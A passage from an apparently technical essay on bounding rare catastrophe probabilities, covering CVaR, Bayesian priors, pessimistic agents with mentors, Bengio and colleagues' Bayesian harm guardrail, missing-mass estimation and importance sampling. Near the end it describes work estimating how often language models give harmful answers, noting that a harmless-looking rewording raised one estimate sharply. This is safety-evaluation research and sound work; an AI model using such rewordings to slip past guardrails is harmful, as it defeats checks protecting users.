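For a fixed η, this is an ordinary unconstrained problem, as *Vulcan* (2018) explains, citing Altman (1999). *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (2015) makes the same conversion for chance constraints. Patil and colleagues raise η when the probability of failure is above the limit and lower it when it is below, until the two match. For a class of continuous-time systems, they prove that the best policy under the limit is also the best policy for some finite η.

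The proof assumes that random disturbances act through the same channels as the controls, and that the penalty on control effort is matched to the size of the disturbances. It also requires that some policy keep the probability of failure strictly below the limit, and that this probability change continuously with the penalty for failure. If these conditions don't hold, a single penalty for failure may not reproduce the policy exactly, but the trade-off between reward and risk remains.

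Supporters of a limit can reply that it is easier to justify in public than a price. People who disagree about how bad a catastrophe would be may still agree that a chance of one in 10,000 is acceptable. Naming a price can also sound like an offer to pay for the right to cause the catastrophe. This is a good reason to state a public rule as a limit, but the choice of limit still depends on costs and benefits.

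Applying the same limit everywhere can waste reward. Suppose that η, the reward gained per unit of extra permitted risk, is 5,000 at one plant and 50,000 at another, and that an accident would be equally bad at either. Moving 0.1 percentage points of permitted risk from the first plant to the second would lower reward by about 5 at the first and raise it by about 50 at the second, with almost no change in the overall risk. People who live near the second plant could reasonably object, and equal limits protect them. But if the same people bear both risks, equal limits give up a net reward of about 45 without making them noticeably safer. An engineer can detect such cases by reporting η along with the limit, since Patil and colleagues' algorithm computes it along with the policy.

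### Conditional value at risk

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is a middle course between a limit on probability and an expected loss. It is the mean of the worst fraction τ of outcomes. For a cost X, the formal definition is

CVaR_τ(X) = min over w of [w + E[(X − w)₊]/τ].

The minimum occurs at the value at risk, the quantile that separates the worst fraction τ of costs from the rest. CVaR equals the mean cost when τ = 1 and approaches the worst possible cost as τ approaches zero.

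An accident occurs in 0.98% of the machine's runs. If we count only the cost L of an accident, the value at risk at τ = 5% is zero because more than 95% of runs have no accident. The CVaR is 0.0098·L/0.05, or about 0.196·L, which is 1,960 for L = 10,000 and 19,600 for L = 100,000. The machine can therefore meet a limit on CVaR at the lower cost and exceed it at the higher one. At τ = 0.5%, the CVaR is L because all of the worst 0.5% of runs end in an accident.

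Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees*, show how to bound CVaR with a simplified model. Let X be the true cost of a run and Y its cost under the model. Suppose that, for any threshold, the probabilities that X and Y stay below it differ by at most ε, and that neither cost can exceed b. If ε is less than τ, then

CVaR_τ(X) ≤ (ε/τ)·b + (1 − ε/τ)·CVaR_(τ−ε)(Y).

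In the worst case, a probability ε that the model assigns to other outcomes should be assigned to the worst cost, b. The worst fraction τ of outcomes then consists of that probability and the worst τ − ε of the model's outcomes. For the machine, the fitted model has no accidents, so its CVaR is zero. With ε = 0.0098 and b = L, the bound is 0.196·L, which equals the true CVaR.

Once ε reaches τ, however, the upper bound is b. Pariente and Indelman calculate ε by adding the expected L1 distance between the two models at each step, so it can grow quickly over a long run. With an L1 distance of 0.006 per step, equivalent to the total variation distance of 0.003 used earlier, ε reaches τ = 5% on the ninth step.

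The bounds were tested on three simulated tasks, in which a robot had to navigate, chase an opponent or push an object. The simplified models replaced a detailed description of the robot's sensors with a single bell curve. In every task, the bounds separated a safe path from a dangerous one, and they took 7.6 to 20.9 times less computation than bounds from the original model.

In the chase, ε exceeded τ, which was 0.5, so a fixed worst cost b would have given the same upper bound for both paths. Pariente and Indelman avoid this by replacing b with the highest cost among the sampled runs, but this makes their guarantee much weaker. With ε = 0.52 and an allowed error of 5%, the guaranteed probability that the bound holds is less than one half.

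The substitution worked in these tests because only the sensor model was simplified, and sampled runs along the dangerous path still encountered the danger. Runs sampled from the machine's fitted model would never include an accident, so the highest sampled cost and the bound on CVaR would both be zero, whatever the value of L.

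## The view that unseen catastrophes should have prior weight

A cap on the probability of catastrophe is only as reliable as the estimate an engineer compares with it, and a model fitted to an uneventful record gives an estimate of zero. Bayesian estimates avoid this because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the data under that hypothesis. An accident rate of 0.0001 per step gives 1,000 uneventful steps a probability of about 90%, and a rate of zero gives them 100%, so observing those steps makes the first rate only slightly less credible relative to the second.

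### What the prior contributes

Let θ be the machine's unknown accident rate. A uniform prior treats every θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After 1,000 steps without an accident, the mean of θ is 1/1,002, which is also the estimate you get by adding one to every count. The Jeffreys prior is proportional to 1/√(θ(1 − θ)) and puts more weight near 0 and 1 than the uniform prior does. Its mean after the same record is 0.5/1,001.

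*J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) describes a prior that gives probability 1/2 to the hypothesis that an exception never happens and spreads the other half uniformly over the possible exception rates. After n uneventful steps, the probability of "never" is (n + 1)/(n + 2). For the machine, with n = 1,000, the probability that accidents are possible is 1/1,002, and their mean rate if they are possible is also 1/1,002. The overall mean rate is the product of the two, about one in a million.

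With L = 10,000 and θ in place of 0.0001, the earlier formula for the machine's value becomes

V = (1 − 0.99·θ·10,000) / (1 − 0.99·(1 − θ)).

The table shows V at the mean rate, and also the average of V over the whole posterior.

| Prior | Mean accident rate | Value at the mean rate | Full posterior expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1/1,002 | −808 | −743 |
| Jeffreys | 0.5/1,001 | −376 | −339 |
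| Haldane | about 1/1,000,000 | 99.0 | 99.2 |

Inserting the mean rate is an approximation because V is not linear in θ. A run ends at its first accident, so each increase in θ lowers the value by less than the one before. The choice of prior matters far more than this correction. The true value is 0.99, but the three priors give estimates with different signs.

The mean rate gives the exact expected loss for a single further step. An engineer with a uniform prior would run the machine for one more step if L were below about 1,012. The limit is about 2,022 with a Jeffreys prior and about a million with a Haldane prior, while the correct limit is about 10,100.

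Accidents bring these estimates together. Without one, the uniform prior's estimate stays at about twice the Jeffreys estimate however long the record, and its ratio to Haldane's keeps growing. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) points out that a single exception makes the posterior from a prior like Haldane's identical to the one from a uniform prior. If the machine had an accident on step 1,001, Haldane's estimate would rise from one in a million to about one in 500. After 100,000 steps with ten accidents, the uniform and Jeffreys estimates would differ by less than 5%.

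The view therefore needs priors that contain real information. Jeffreys described a prior for ignorance as "merely the formal statement of that ignorance", in a passage quoted in *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008). An engineer usually knows more than that. Suppose that similar machines have had about one accident per 10,000 steps, and that the engineer's prior counts this as 10,000 steps of evidence. After the new record, the mean rate is 1/11,000 and the value at that rate is about 9.9, much closer to the truth. (The engineer also needs a figure for L, and a heavy-tailed distribution over L can make the expected loss infinite.)

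### The chance that the argument is wrong

Haldane's prior leaves room for the possibility that "never" is false. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, apply the same idea to expert reports on catastrophic risks. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the report's argument is sound. The report estimates P(X | A), but a decision maker needs

P(X) = P(X | A)·P(A) + P(X | ¬A)·P(¬A).

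Suppose that a report puts the probability of catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw. If it is flawed, the catastrophe is still very unlikely, again one in a thousand. Then

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶.

The answer is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second term, so lowering the report's own estimate would hardly change it. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), which uses the argument in a legal setting, mentions a physicist who spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. When an estimate is that low, almost all of the risk comes from the chance that the argument behind it is flawed.

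One chance in a thousand is a reasonable assumption. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They also examine a safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory, which put the probability of one kind of disaster below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year. The analysis had about 30 steps, so an error rate of one in 10,000 per step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one error. It did contain a flaw, because it did not account for the fact that nobody could have observed a world in which such a disaster had already destroyed the Earth. The collider had run for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom corrected this in 2005. Their corrected estimate was even lower, below 10⁻¹² per year, so a flaw in a safety argument does not imply that the danger is real.

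Another of their examples is the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test. Its designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15. Their model had left out a lithium-7 reaction that supplied most of the energy.

For the machine, A could be the statement that the fitted model lists every possible outcome. Then P(X | A) is zero and only the second term remains. If, after 1,000 steps, the engineer still thinks there is a 10% chance that the list is incomplete, and would expect an accident rate of 0.001 if it is, the overall rate is 0.0001. This happens to be the true rate, but neither the 10% nor the 0.001 comes from the 1,000 steps.

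Ord and colleagues answer several objections. An unsound argument could mean that the risk is lower than estimated, but an estimate already close to zero leaves far more room for error above it than below. Nobody can bring P(¬A) to zero, but independent arguments for the same conclusion can reduce it. They also apply the formula to their own paper. Even if there were a 90% chance that they were wrong and the report's figure should stand, the combined estimate would be about 10⁻⁷, a hundred times the report's figure.

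### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, turn prior weight into a rule for action. Their agent has a countable class of world models, each with a positive prior weight, and receives rewards between 0 and 1. It can hand any decision to a mentor, who may be a person or a policy already known to be safe. At each step, the agent does the following:

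1. It updates the weights by Bayes' rule and ranks the world models by weight.
2. It takes models from the top of the ranking until their total weight exceeds a chosen fraction β, such as 0.95.
3. It finds the policy with the highest worst-case value over those models. Call that value Y.
4. It draws one world model at random according to the weights, and draws a model of the mentor's behaviour in the same way. It then computes X, the value of following that mentor in that world.
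5. It lets the mentor choose the action if X exceeds Y plus a random positive amount, or if Y is zero. Otherwise it follows its own policy.

Without the mentor, a pessimistic agent would avoid anything untried and learn little. Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of consulting the mentor tends to zero and that the agent's own policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's.

If the world models for the machine differed only in θ and began with equal weights, β = 0.95 would keep every rate up to about 0.003, the same range as in the robust planner's uncertainty set. The two methods differ on events with no precedent, which Cohen and Hutter's main safety theorem covers.

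Let E be any event that has not yet happened, and let μ be the true world model. Define μ_E as a copy of μ that makes the same predictions until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. If w(μ_E) is the prior weight of this copy, the theorem amounts to

P(the agent never causes E for the first time by its own choice) ≥ 1 − (1 − β)/w(μ_E).

The proof relies on the fact that no data can separate μ from μ_E before E happens, so the ratio of their weights stays fixed. The weight of the true model can fall by chance, but the probability that it ever falls to 1/c of its starting value is at most 1/c. If β is close enough to 1, μ_E therefore probably stays among the plausible models. While it does, any policy that begins by causing E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then prefers any policy with a positive worst-case value, or turns to the mentor if there is none.

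Nobody has to describe E in advance or know that it is harmful. But the true model must be in the class, and the rewards that actually occur must stay above some positive minimum. The class must also contain every world model that a program can compute within certain limits on time and memory, and a program must be able to recognize E within similar limits. If μ_E has a prior weight of one in a million, keeping the probability of failure below 1% requires 1 − β to be at most 10⁻⁸.

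The theorem gives little protection against the machine's accident. It defines an event by the history so far and the action just chosen, and leaves out any chance outcome that follows. Running the machine has 1,000 precedents, so the theorem does not stop the agent from running it again and having a rare accident. It would apply to a new action, such as running the machine with its safety guard removed.

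The agent is also an ideal rather than a practical program. Cohen and Hutter's approximate algorithm plans over every possible history up to a horizon that depends on the discount factor. With γ = 0.99 and an accuracy of 0.01, the horizon is 459 steps. Even with only two possibilities per step, the algorithm would have to consider about 10¹³⁸ histories.

### Consulting an adviser before a dangerous action

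Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, also uses an outside adviser, but not worst-case planning. The adviser helps the learner avoid traps, which are states that permanently lower the reward it can get. If one of two untried actions leads to a trap and nothing indicates which, no learner can do well in both versions of the problem without outside knowledge, which here comes from the adviser.

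Kosoy assumes a "sane" adviser, who never lowers the best achievable long-run value and who takes a long-run optimal action with a probability above some ε. The learner starts with N equally weighted hypotheses, each describing the environment and the adviser's behaviour. It picks a hypothesis at random according to the current weights and follows the best policy under that hypothesis for a fixed number of steps. If the adviser would never take the learner's planned action under any one of the remaining hypotheses, the learner lets the adviser choose instead.

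When the adviser takes an action, the learner can rule out every hypothesis under which a sane adviser would have avoided it. Each consultation therefore provides some information on average, which limits how many the learner needs. As γ approaches 1, the number of consultations grows in proportion to (1 − γ)^(−1/4), and the shortfall from the best policy, as a fraction of the largest possible value, shrinks in proportion to (1 − γ)^(1/4). Reducing the bound on the shortfall by a factor of ten requires a planning horizon 10,000 times as long.

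The method can also miss a rare danger. The learner discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold η, so that it can take small calculated risks. If it discards the true hypothesis, it may then take a fatal action without asking. With N hypotheses, the chance of ever discarding the true one, averaged over the prior, is at most η·(N − 1), or about 1% when N = 100 and η = 0.0001.

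Sanity is a demanding condition for the adviser as well. Suppose an accident permanently breaks the machine and causes a loss on every later step. Each step of running the machine then slightly lowers the long-run value, so a sane adviser would never run it, even though running it for a while can be worthwhile with discounting.

Later work relies less on a fixed list of hypotheses. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), the agent asks a mentor for help when its state is far from those where the mentor has already given relevant answers, and it aims to avoid catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor would. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) removes the mentor and lets the agent abstain when an input looks unfamiliar. Its performance bound grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions, so the bound is most useful when there are few. Neither approach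 would help with the machine, because a running machine is the most familiar state in the record.

### Bounding harm by a cautious but plausible theory

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar set of hypotheses to check actions that another system proposes. Each hypothesis, which the paper calls a theory, gives probabilities for the data and for harm. The guardrail takes the highest probability of harm that any plausible theory predicts, and rejects the action if it is above a threshold.

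To decide which theories are plausible, the guardrail ranks them by posterior weight. It keeps a theory if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those above it. Let w* be the prior weight of the true theory. If α is less than δ·w*, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every step and for every proposed action,

P(harm | true theory) ≤ the largest P(harm | theory) among the theories kept.

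The reasoning resembles Cohen and Hutter's. The posterior weight of the true theory falls below δ times its prior weight with probability at most δ. Otherwise its weight is above α, and since the weights sum to 1, it passes the test. The data do not have to be independent. If they are independent draws from one distribution, a simpler bound eventually holds, namely the probability of harm under the theory for which posterior weight times probability of harm is largest. The theorem does not specify how much data this requires.

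Suppose the engineer gives a prior weight of 99% to the theory that accidents never happen and 1% to the true theory, that they happen at a rate of 0.0001 per step. With δ = 5%, α must be below 0.0005. After 1,000 steps without an accident, the true theory still has a posterior weight of about 0.9%, so the guardrail keeps it and correctly bounds the risk of the next step at 0.0001. If the engineer had left that theory out, the bound would be zero.

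Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm's average reward depended on its features and on a hidden pattern, one of 1,024 equally likely possibilities. A reward above a threshold made the machine explode and ended the episode, which otherwise lasted 25 steps. They ran 10,000 episodes for each guardrail and compared the results with two alternatives, one that used the average probability of harm over all theories and one that used the true theory.

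The guardrail rarely rejected anything when α was near 1, and explosions were frequent. With α near 0, it rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. At intermediate values, it did about as well as the simple average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. A 95% guarantee would require α to be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005, which is in the overcautious range. The true pattern was always among the candidates and explosions were common, so the experiment supports the mathematics but provides no evidence about rare or unlisted harms.

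*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) extends this programme to the predictor that would supply the probabilities. They propose training an AI system to approximate a Bayesian posterior over statements about the world, without rewarding it for the effects of its answers. A guardrail then withholds any answer whose release would raise the predicted odds of harm too much. Their theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, one that would underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. The bound is the product of the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with similar training loss before training and the largest factor by which training can multiply that share.

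This theorem measures safety relative to the posterior. Bengio and colleagues leave open whether the data contain enough information for the posterior to reflect the relevant hazards, and they exclude harm caused by honest mistakes due to a lack of data. Underestimating the accident rate after 1,000 uneventful steps would be such a mistake.

### Hypotheses that nobody can list

All these methods require the right hypothesis to have some weight, but nobody can write down every way a model might be wrong. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), which combines several theories to assess whether AI systems are conscious, considers reserving some probability for an unknown theory. Its authors decided against it because they didn't know what prior to give such a theory or what it would predict.

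Some who hold this view base the prior on experience. Ord and colleagues estimate P(¬A) from how often similar arguments have failed, which requires no list of possible flaws. *A Bayesian Model of Credence in Low Energy Supersymmetry* (2024) also cites past experience in similar contexts when it gives a modest probability to explanations that no physicist has thought of, and it compares optimists and pessimists who disagree about that probability. A record of past failures can show how often arguments go wrong, but it is much less informative about P(X | ¬A), the chance of catastrophe when they do. Ord and colleagues concede that we have very little idea of its value for particle colliders.

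Cohen and Hutter avoid the list by including every world model that a program can compute within given limits. The class then contains hypotheses nobody has considered, but each may have a tiny weight. Suppose the prior halves with every extra bit of program, as is common in this theory, and describing E takes 100 bits. Then μ_E has about 10⁻³⁰ times the weight of μ, and 1 − β must be even smaller. An agent that cautious would also take seriously a vast number of models in which harmless novelties end all reward. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a long time first, which raises the weight of the true model. But this cannot change the ratio of the weights of μ and μ_E, because the two models make the same predictions until E happens.

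The forum critique *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* objects that the bound from Bengio, Cohen and colleagues guarantees nothing if the true theory is missing, and that checking whether the list of theories is adequate amounts to solving the original safety problem. The 2024 paper's partial answer is that, with independent data, the posterior settles on whichever theories are closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence. But a theory can be very close by this measure and still be useless for bounding harm, like the earlier predictor that gave the accident a one-in-a-billion probability. The paper also lists as an open problem how to derive bounds from partial explanations, like the stories people tell themselves about what could go wrong. For the machine, such a story might be that a bearing overheats and seizes, which doesn't require a complete model of the factory.

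The lack of predictions is harder to overcome than the lack of a prior. Like the penalty for outcomes outside a prediction set, an unknown catastrophe that is equally likely and equally bad under every policy changes no decision. Ord and colleagues use this point to explain why their argument does not forbid dropping a pencil, since not dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world. Prior weight therefore affects a choice only if the engineer has some idea which actions make the catastrophe more likely. Cohen and Hutter are suspicious of unprecedented actions, and Kosoy of actions that an adviser might refuse to take. Both rules are sensible, but they can fail. For example, under Cohen and Hutter's rule, shutting the machine down for the first time would be suspicious even if smoke had appeared.

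Leaving out the unknown hypothesis is also a choice, since it sets that hypothesis's probability to zero. The paper on the consciousness model warns that its results hold only relative to current theories, and describes a plan to redistribute probability as new theories appear. That works when waiting to correct the model does little harm, but the machine's engineer may learn of the missing hypothesis only from the accident.

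## Whether data can limit the probability of an outcome never seen

Several calculations above used 0.003 as the highest accident probability that is still plausible after 1,000 steps without an accident. This figure comes from a simple rule that works for any event an engineer can name in advance. It is harder to put an upper limit on the probability of events nobody has named, and in either case, showing that the probability is very small can take more data than anyone could collect.

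### The rule of three

If an event has probability q in each of n independent trials, the probability of never seeing it is (1 − q)^n. The rule keeps every q that gives an uneventful record a probability of at least 5%:

(1 − q)^n ≥ 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − q) ≥ −2.996. For small q, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, so q can be at most about 3/n. An operation that has gone well 100 times could therefore still go wrong about 3% of the time. Hanley and Lippman-Hand published this rule in a medical journal in 1983, under the title *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, advise surgeons to remember it when they read of a complication rate of zero.

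The 95% confidence belongs to the method. If q is really above 3/n, fewer than 5% of records of that length will be free of the event, so the rule will rarely mislead an engineer who uses it. It does not follow that this particular machine has a 95% chance of being safer than the limit, since that would depend on a prior. (The Clopper–Pearson figure of 0.0037 for the same 1,000 steps is higher because that interval reserves half of the 5% for errors in the other direction.)

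Suppose that L = 10,000 and that the engineer will run the machine only with evidence that its value is at least 50. By the earlier formula, its value is at least 50 when the accident probability q is at most about 0.00005. By the rule of three, showing that q is this low takes about 60,000 steps without an accident. With L = 100,000 it takes about 600,000, because a loss ten times as large requires q to be about ten times smaller.

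The real machine has an accident probability of 0.0001, so it should fail this test, and it has only a 0.25% chance of passing. But the test also rejects many good machines. A machine with an accident probability of 0.00001 has a value of 90, yet it has a 45% chance of at least one accident in 60,000 steps. An engineer could plan to allow one accident, which raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n and lengthens the test to about 94,000 steps.

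The limit is easy to misuse in a larger calculation. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that upper 95% limits can backfire when used in decisions, and recommends being candid rather than conservative, with a prior that includes what the analyst knows. A planner makes this mistake if it treats the 0.003 limit as the accident's actual probability, as the robust planner did when it left a worthwhile machine off.

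Adding up several limits makes the problem worse, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out. Suppose the engineer lists ten kinds of accident, and none of them happens in 1,000 steps. The limit for each is 0.003, so the ten limits add up to 0.03. But "any of the ten" is also an event that never happened, so the same record limits its probability to 0.003. The engineer can use this lower limit only because they wrote the list before looking at the record.

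### Outcomes that nobody listed

The rule does not work for "an outcome of a type not yet seen", because which types count as unseen depends on the record. By definition, no such outcome is in the record, so the rule would give a limit of 3/n whatever the data. If all 1,000 observations were of different types, the limit would be 0.003, even though the next observation would probably be of a new type as well.

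Statisticians call the total probability of these types the missing mass. The standard estimate of it grew out of Alan Turing and I. J. Good's wartime work at Bletchley Park, and Good published it in 1953. Suppose the machine's control system writes a code to a log whenever it corrects a fault, and the log has 1,000 entries:

| Times a code appears | Number of codes | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
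| 2 | 10 | 20 |
| 5 | 12 | 60 |
| 100 | 4 | 400 |
| 500 | 1 | 500 |

The Good–Turing estimate is the share of entries whose code appears exactly once, here 20/1,000, or 2%. Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj (2024) explain in *Just Wing It* why this share estimates the chance that the next entry has a new code. If we remove one entry from the log and treat it as the next observation, its code is new to the remaining 999 entries only if it appeared once in the full log. Doing this for every entry gives 20 new codes in 1,000 attempts.

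For independent data, the estimate has a bias of at most 1/n. Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh (2017), in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation*, show that its worst-case mean squared error is between 0.608/n and 0.618/n when n is large. With 1,000 entries, that is a typical error of 2.5 percentage points. Their formula for the error under a particular distribution gives about 0.6 points for a log like the one above. They also prove that no estimate can have a worst-case mean squared error below 0.25/n. Guaranteeing a typical error of 0.0001 for every distribution would therefore take at least 25 million observations.

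Good–Turing works poorly on the machine's own record. All 1,000 steps are of one type, "running", so no type appears exactly once and the estimated probability of an unseen type is zero. Inserting the observed counts into the error formula also gives zero. The engineer would be as falsely certain as with the fitted model.

A confidence limit avoids this, at a price. Rajaraman and colleagues quote a result by McAllester and Schapire from 2000: with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate differs from the missing mass by at most

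2/n + √(2·ln(3/δ)/n) · (1 + 2·ln(3n/δ)).

*Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (Favaro and Naulet, 2023) gives another interval that holds for any distribution. The table shows the upper limits at 95% confidence for a record that contains only "running".

| Method | 1,000 steps | 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of three, for "anything but running" | 0.003 | 0.000003 |
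| Favaro and Naulet | 0.16 | 0.0002 |
| McAllester and Schapire | none (the formula exceeds 1) | 0.11 |

Favaro and Naulet describe their constants as somewhat pessimistic, so part of the gap comes from the proofs. The rest comes from not having a list of outcomes. An engineer who decides in advance that anything other than "running" counts as an accident can use the first row, but that doesn't work for a system with thousands of normal outcomes.

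For decisions, the size of the error relative to the missing mass matters more than its absolute size. An estimator that always answers zero has a tiny absolute error once the record is long, but it is useless for calculating an expected loss. Favaro and Naulet prove that for any estimator, any n and any permitted relative error below 100%, some distribution makes the estimator exceed that error almost every time. For example, 1,000 uneventful steps hardly distinguish an accident probability of 0.0001 from one of 0.00001, although the first implies ten times the expected loss. Favaro and Naulet recover a guarantee by assuming that the probabilities of increasingly rare types fall off in a regular way. Words in a language roughly follow such a pattern, but there is much less reason to expect it of industrial accidents.

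One can instead bound the frequency of each unseen type separately. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, checking about 700,000 samples of ChatGPT traffic for new kinds of misbehaviour. They assumed that there were at most ten new types and that the check would catch any type that appeared at least ten times. The total chance of a miss is then at most 5% if each type has at most a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times, which requires about 20 expected appearances, or a frequency of 0.00286%. They found no new type, so any that existed was probably rarer than that. The rule of three would require only three expected appearances, but it applies to a single event that the checker knows how to recognize.

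### Observations that come in runs

Good–Turing can fail badly when successive observations depend on each other, as they do in an MDP. Pananjady and colleagues give the example of a process that usually stays in its current state and occasionally jumps to another at random. Suppose there are a million states and the chance of a jump is 1% per step. A record of 1,000 steps will contain about 11 states, so the missing mass is over 99.99%. But nearly every state in the record appears many times in a row, so the Good–Turing estimate is at most 1% on average.

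For each observation, WingIt leaves out that step and a window of neighbouring steps, then checks whether the state appears anywhere in the rest of the record. The window must be longer than the mixing time, roughly the number of steps before the state barely depends on where the process started. The mean squared error of the estimate is then of the order of the mixing time divided by the number of steps in the record, up to a logarithmic factor, whatever the number of states. No method can improve on this by more than that factor. A record of 1,000 steps from a process with a mixing time of 100 is therefore about as informative as ten independent observations.

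WingIt estimates missing mass in the long-run distribution of a process that keeps returning to its states. A machine that stays broken after an accident violates this assumption. Its long-run distribution puts all the probability on "broken", so the missing mass is 1 until it breaks. The engineer instead needs the chance of an accident during the next job.

Missing mass also doesn't measure severity. In the fault log, the unseen 2% could be all harmless sensor glitches or could include a fire. Even an exact figure gives only the cap q̄ in the earlier bound, and combining it with the worst value means assuming that every new code is a fire. With L = 10,000, a missing mass of 2% would add a penalty of about 200 per entry, against a reward of 1 per step. The engineer could reduce this penalty by showing that most new codes are harmless, but the counts don't contain that information.

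### Assuming that nothing possible is very rare

A confidence interval cannot prove that a transition is impossible. If the transition never occurs in n trials, the upper end of the Clopper–Pearson interval for its probability is 1 − (τ/2)^(1/n), where τ is the permitted error. This limit falls as n grows but never reaches zero.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues describe a common way around this and use it for some of their robust shields. They assume that every possible transition has a probability of at least p_min, then add up the lower confidence limits on the probabilities of all the transitions they have seen. If the sum is greater than 1 − p_min, the remaining probability is too small for another transition, so they conclude that none exists.

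The machine kept running at all n observed steps, so the lower limit on the probability that "running" follows "running" is (τ/2)^(1/n). With n = 1,000 and τ = 0.05, that limit is 0.9963. If p_min is 0.01, the limit exceeds 1 − p_min = 0.99, and the engineer concludes that accidents are impossible. If p_min is 0.001, the limit is below 0.999, and the engineer needs more data. The next table gives the number of uneventful steps the test requires and the chance that the real machine, with an accident probability of 0.0001, passes it.

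| Assumed p_min | Steps required | Chance of wrongly ruling out accidents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 368 | 96% |
| 0.001 | 3,688 | 69% |
| 0.0001 | 36,887 | 2.5% |

The assumption is false in the first two rows, and the test then usually gives the wrong answer. In effect, the data rule out high accident probabilities, p_min rules out low ones, and the test succeeds when the two ranges meet. Without the assumption, the same data still limit the accident's probability, to 0.001 in the second row. The assumption replaces that limit with zero, which removes a possible loss of about 100 per step from the calculation when L = 100,000.

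The test is also harder to pass when the record is more varied. Suppose 950 of the 1,000 steps led to "running" and 50 to a jam. The lower limits are 0.9346 and 0.0373, which add up to 0.9719. The machine now fails even for p_min = 0.01, although every step still led to one of the same two states. Most of the gap between this sum and 1 comes from uncertainty about how the probability divides between running and jamming, which is irrelevant to accidents.

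The assumption that every possible outcome has a probability of at least p_min per step is reasonable for a board game played with dice, or for a simulator whose code the engineer can read. It is much harder to defend for a physical machine, because good engineering makes failures rarer without making them impossible. A better design therefore makes any given p_min less plausible. The correct value also depends on the length of a step. If the engineer records the machine's state 100 times as often, an accident probability of 0.0001 per step becomes about 0.000001, and a p_min of 0.0001 that was correct becomes too high even though the machine hasn't changed.

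### Searching instead of waiting

Waiting for a rare failure wastes nearly every trial, so engineers also look for failures deliberately. *Online Learning 2*, a forum post about an idea of Jessica Taylor's, gives a theoretical argument for this. A learner that draws situations at random needs more trials when catastrophes are rarer. If it instead draws them from a guess about where catastrophes lie, the number of trials depends on how good the guess is, not on how rare catastrophes are. The guess must give each dangerous situation at least a fixed fraction of its share of the real risk. According to the post, this may be very difficult to achieve for every action, and the learner also needs a phase in which catastrophes do no harm.

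A search can show that a failure is possible, but not how probable it is. To estimate the probability, engineers use importance sampling, which makes the failure common in the tests and then corrects for the increased frequency. Suppose that accidents happen whenever, and only when, a voltage spike hits the machine, and that spikes have a known probability of 0.0001 per step. The engineer runs a simulator in which spikes occur half the time, and counts each accident as 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002 of an accident. A thousand simulated steps produce about 500 accidents and an estimate close to 0.0001, with a standard error of about 3%. Ordinary simulation would need about ten million steps for the same precision.

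The saving depends on knowing how often spikes occur. The fitted model gives them a probability of zero. If the engineer uses that probability, each simulated accident has a weight of zero, and the estimate is zero even after 500 accidents.

Early applications to learned systems came from robotics and driving. Uesato and colleagues' *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) used failures of weaker versions of an agent, which fail more often, to predict where the final version would fail. In simulated driving and humanoid control, this method found failures and estimated their rates in minutes to hours instead of days. Feng and colleagues' *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) trained the simulated traffic around a car to create dangerous moments, and reported evaluations between 1,000 and 100,000 times faster than ordinary testing.

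Much of the recent work concerns language models, whose answers vary from one attempt to the next. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to several models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always used the most probable next word. When sampled 10,000 times on each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

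To estimate these probabilities from fewer samples, they altered the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more likely, then reweighted the results to correct for the change. The estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 were enough for probabilities near one in 10,000. The comparison left out requests for which none of the 10,000 ordinary answers was harmful, so it didn't test the method on outcomes that ordinary sampling had never produced. For one request, the estimate was five in a trillion, which is too low to check by ordinary sampling. A harmless-looking rewording of the same request raised the estimate to 15 in 10,000.

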